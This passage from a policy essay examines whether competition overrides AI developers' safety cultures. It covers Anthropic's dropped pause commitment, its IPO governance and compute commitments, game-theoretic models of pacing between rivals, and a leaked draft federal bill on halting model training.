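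Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. People chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind was weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot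 show how people race when strangers would bear the harm.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic is the best test of whether competition overrides a developer's culture, because it promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did and later withdrew the promise. Its 2023 policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if precautions fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company replaced this policy on 24 February 2026.

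Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the selection argument, and it comes from a company that competition might eliminate. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

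Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the tests were ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also doubted that it could meet its own highest standards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

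The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of the industry-wide recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to publish a list of safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. By 26 May Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

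Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. The Effective Altruism Forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that earlier policies had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless others are not delaying". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable.

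The revision supports the objection only in part. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and that it had met its existing standards at reasonable cost. So competition had not yet forced it to break the promise, but its leaders expected that it one day would and changed the rule first. That expectation still matters because it can spread. If every developer drops its promises because it expects the others to race, they will race even if each would have preferred not to.

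Anthropic may also have given up a way to make its rivals safer, as a believable commitment did in the two-team calculation. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. At the end of 2025, the frameworks of OpenAI and Meta still required a halt at their most dangerous level. Anthropic could answer that it has at least four rivals, and that in a crowded race nobody slows down because one competitor does. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody has evidence on how OpenAI or Google would have reacted if Anthropic had paused.

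### What shareholders can and cannot force

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as presenting "closing the loop", which means using the company's models to build better ones, as the core of its business plan. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

In the same document, Anthropic warns that this could pass a flaw in one model into its successors, where it could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. But they show that what Anthropic thinks it needs to do to keep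 up with its competitors could also leave it too little time for testing.

Anthropic described its culture differently to different audiences. Before ringing the opening bell on the first day of trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, NPR reports. Mowshowitz thinks that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" and a warning that the company might not achieve that purpose.

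Whatever investors make of this, they have very little power to vote for a change. The shares divide control as follows:

| Holder | Power |
|---|---|
| Public shareholders | One vote per share, but always outvoted by the founders on ordinary matters |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of three of the seven directors |
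| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| Employees other than founders | A special class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose. This gives directors a legal defence if they sacrifice profit for safety, but it doesn't oblige them to do so, because they decide how much weight to give each.

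The trust does more to protect the company from shareholders than to protect the public from the founders. All seven founders together can dissolve it with a majority of the shareholders' votes. The founders can also lose their own protection. If fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their special share for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which KSL notes is a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

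So a shareholder who wants Anthropic to cut its testing short cannot replace the directors. She can sell her shares, and a lower share price would make employees poorer and new money more expensive to raise. The stronger pressure probably comes from the company's commitments to buy compute, which its voting structure does not change. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue, so the company needs to grow very fast for years.

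Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the founders and the trust had helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months, "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". A delay by a company that had just fallen behind would be much better evidence that its culture can hold up under competition.

### Why developers in one market still differ

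Developers facing the same customers and investors behave differently, so competition does not determine everything. Anthropic gave METR access close to that of its own risk assessors, while OpenAI offered narrower terms a month later. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework more than twice the score it gave xAI's. Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that it would not slow down on its own.

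A defender of the objection could reply that better documents and wider access for assessors demand little of a company, and that the leading American developers are still only a few months apart in what their models can do. On this view, culture can shape everything except speed. That may be true, but access for assessors and protection for staff can prevent accidents even if every company moves at the same pace. Companies can also choose how to use their time, so two developers that release models on the same day may have spent very different amounts of the previous month on testing.

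Safety can also help a company compete. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts researchers who might otherwise refuse to work on frontier models. That reputation did not keep one of them, Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September. The State of AI, a news site, reports that he joined because of the reputation and told the Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Customers also reward safety, but mainly safety that protects them.

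Because researchers are scarce, they can put pressure on their employers. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that companies fear staff will leave if they decide their employer is "the bad guys". In 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called on the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast the most advanced AI develops. This appears to be the petition that Jasmine Wang promoted.

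The letter asked the government to act and did not ask employers to slow down alone, so many signatories may accept the objection's main premise, that a company can do little while its rivals carry on. Staff pressure can also work against caution. The OpenAI employees who forced Altman's return in 2023 were defending their chief executive against the board, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares.

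### Slowing down together

Amodei argued for a common limit in an essay on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded assessors inside companies, coordination between developers on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon said they supported pacing. Altman later described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said this was bad.

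In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unlike the teams in the older model, the companies can watch each other and change speed at any time.

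Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so two well-informed and entirely selfish companies would rather race unless doing so carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5% a year. A 5% annual chance of catastrophe is far more than most of the public would accept.

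A developer's culture matters in two ways. First, Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily. Second, when the danger is moderately high, each company does what it expects the other to do, so racing and pacing are both stable. This resembles the weak-link game, in which a manager's message helped because employees wanted the same thing but could not rely on one another. A public statement by Amodei or Altman could help in the same way, but if the danger looks small to the companies, their interests conflict and the statement will change little.

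However, these expectations are fragile. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that if companies doubt their rivals' rationality, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no company would want to change course alone. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that it is safer for teams not to know how close their rivals are. The results differ mainly because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close makes them cut corners. In the later model, companies respond to each other over years, and each needs to see that the other is also holding back. That seems closer to what AI developers face, and it gives embedded assessors a second use,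 letting rivals check on one another.

The number of companies also matters in these newer models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. But an agreement among a few large companies also has an obvious drawback. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

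### Who could order a halt

If a developer cannot stop alone because of its competitors, it should want someone else to be able to stop all developers. This makes Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, awkward evidence. Wiblin says the company had circulated the draft privately.

Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the regulator's opinion. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly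 meet the test.

The draft would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, accept independent evaluations or report incidents, which would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. It lists the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but because of a drafting gap in the leaked text, the clause has no effect as written.

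Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and attributed the trouble to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. According to Wiblin, the changes Anthropic had described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate "kill switches", but not halt training or deployment.

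A high bar is a respectable safeguard against political abuse. Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration during 2026, and Wiblin accepts that hostile officials would probably use a broad power to extract political concessions from the company and do nothing about research that was actually dangerous. If they halted Anthropic alone, its rivals would carry on, which is the outcome that Anthropic's revised policy was meant to avoid. But that is a reason to spread the power among several authorities. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that the judge would remain a check and a halt would no longer depend on one member of the president's cabinet.
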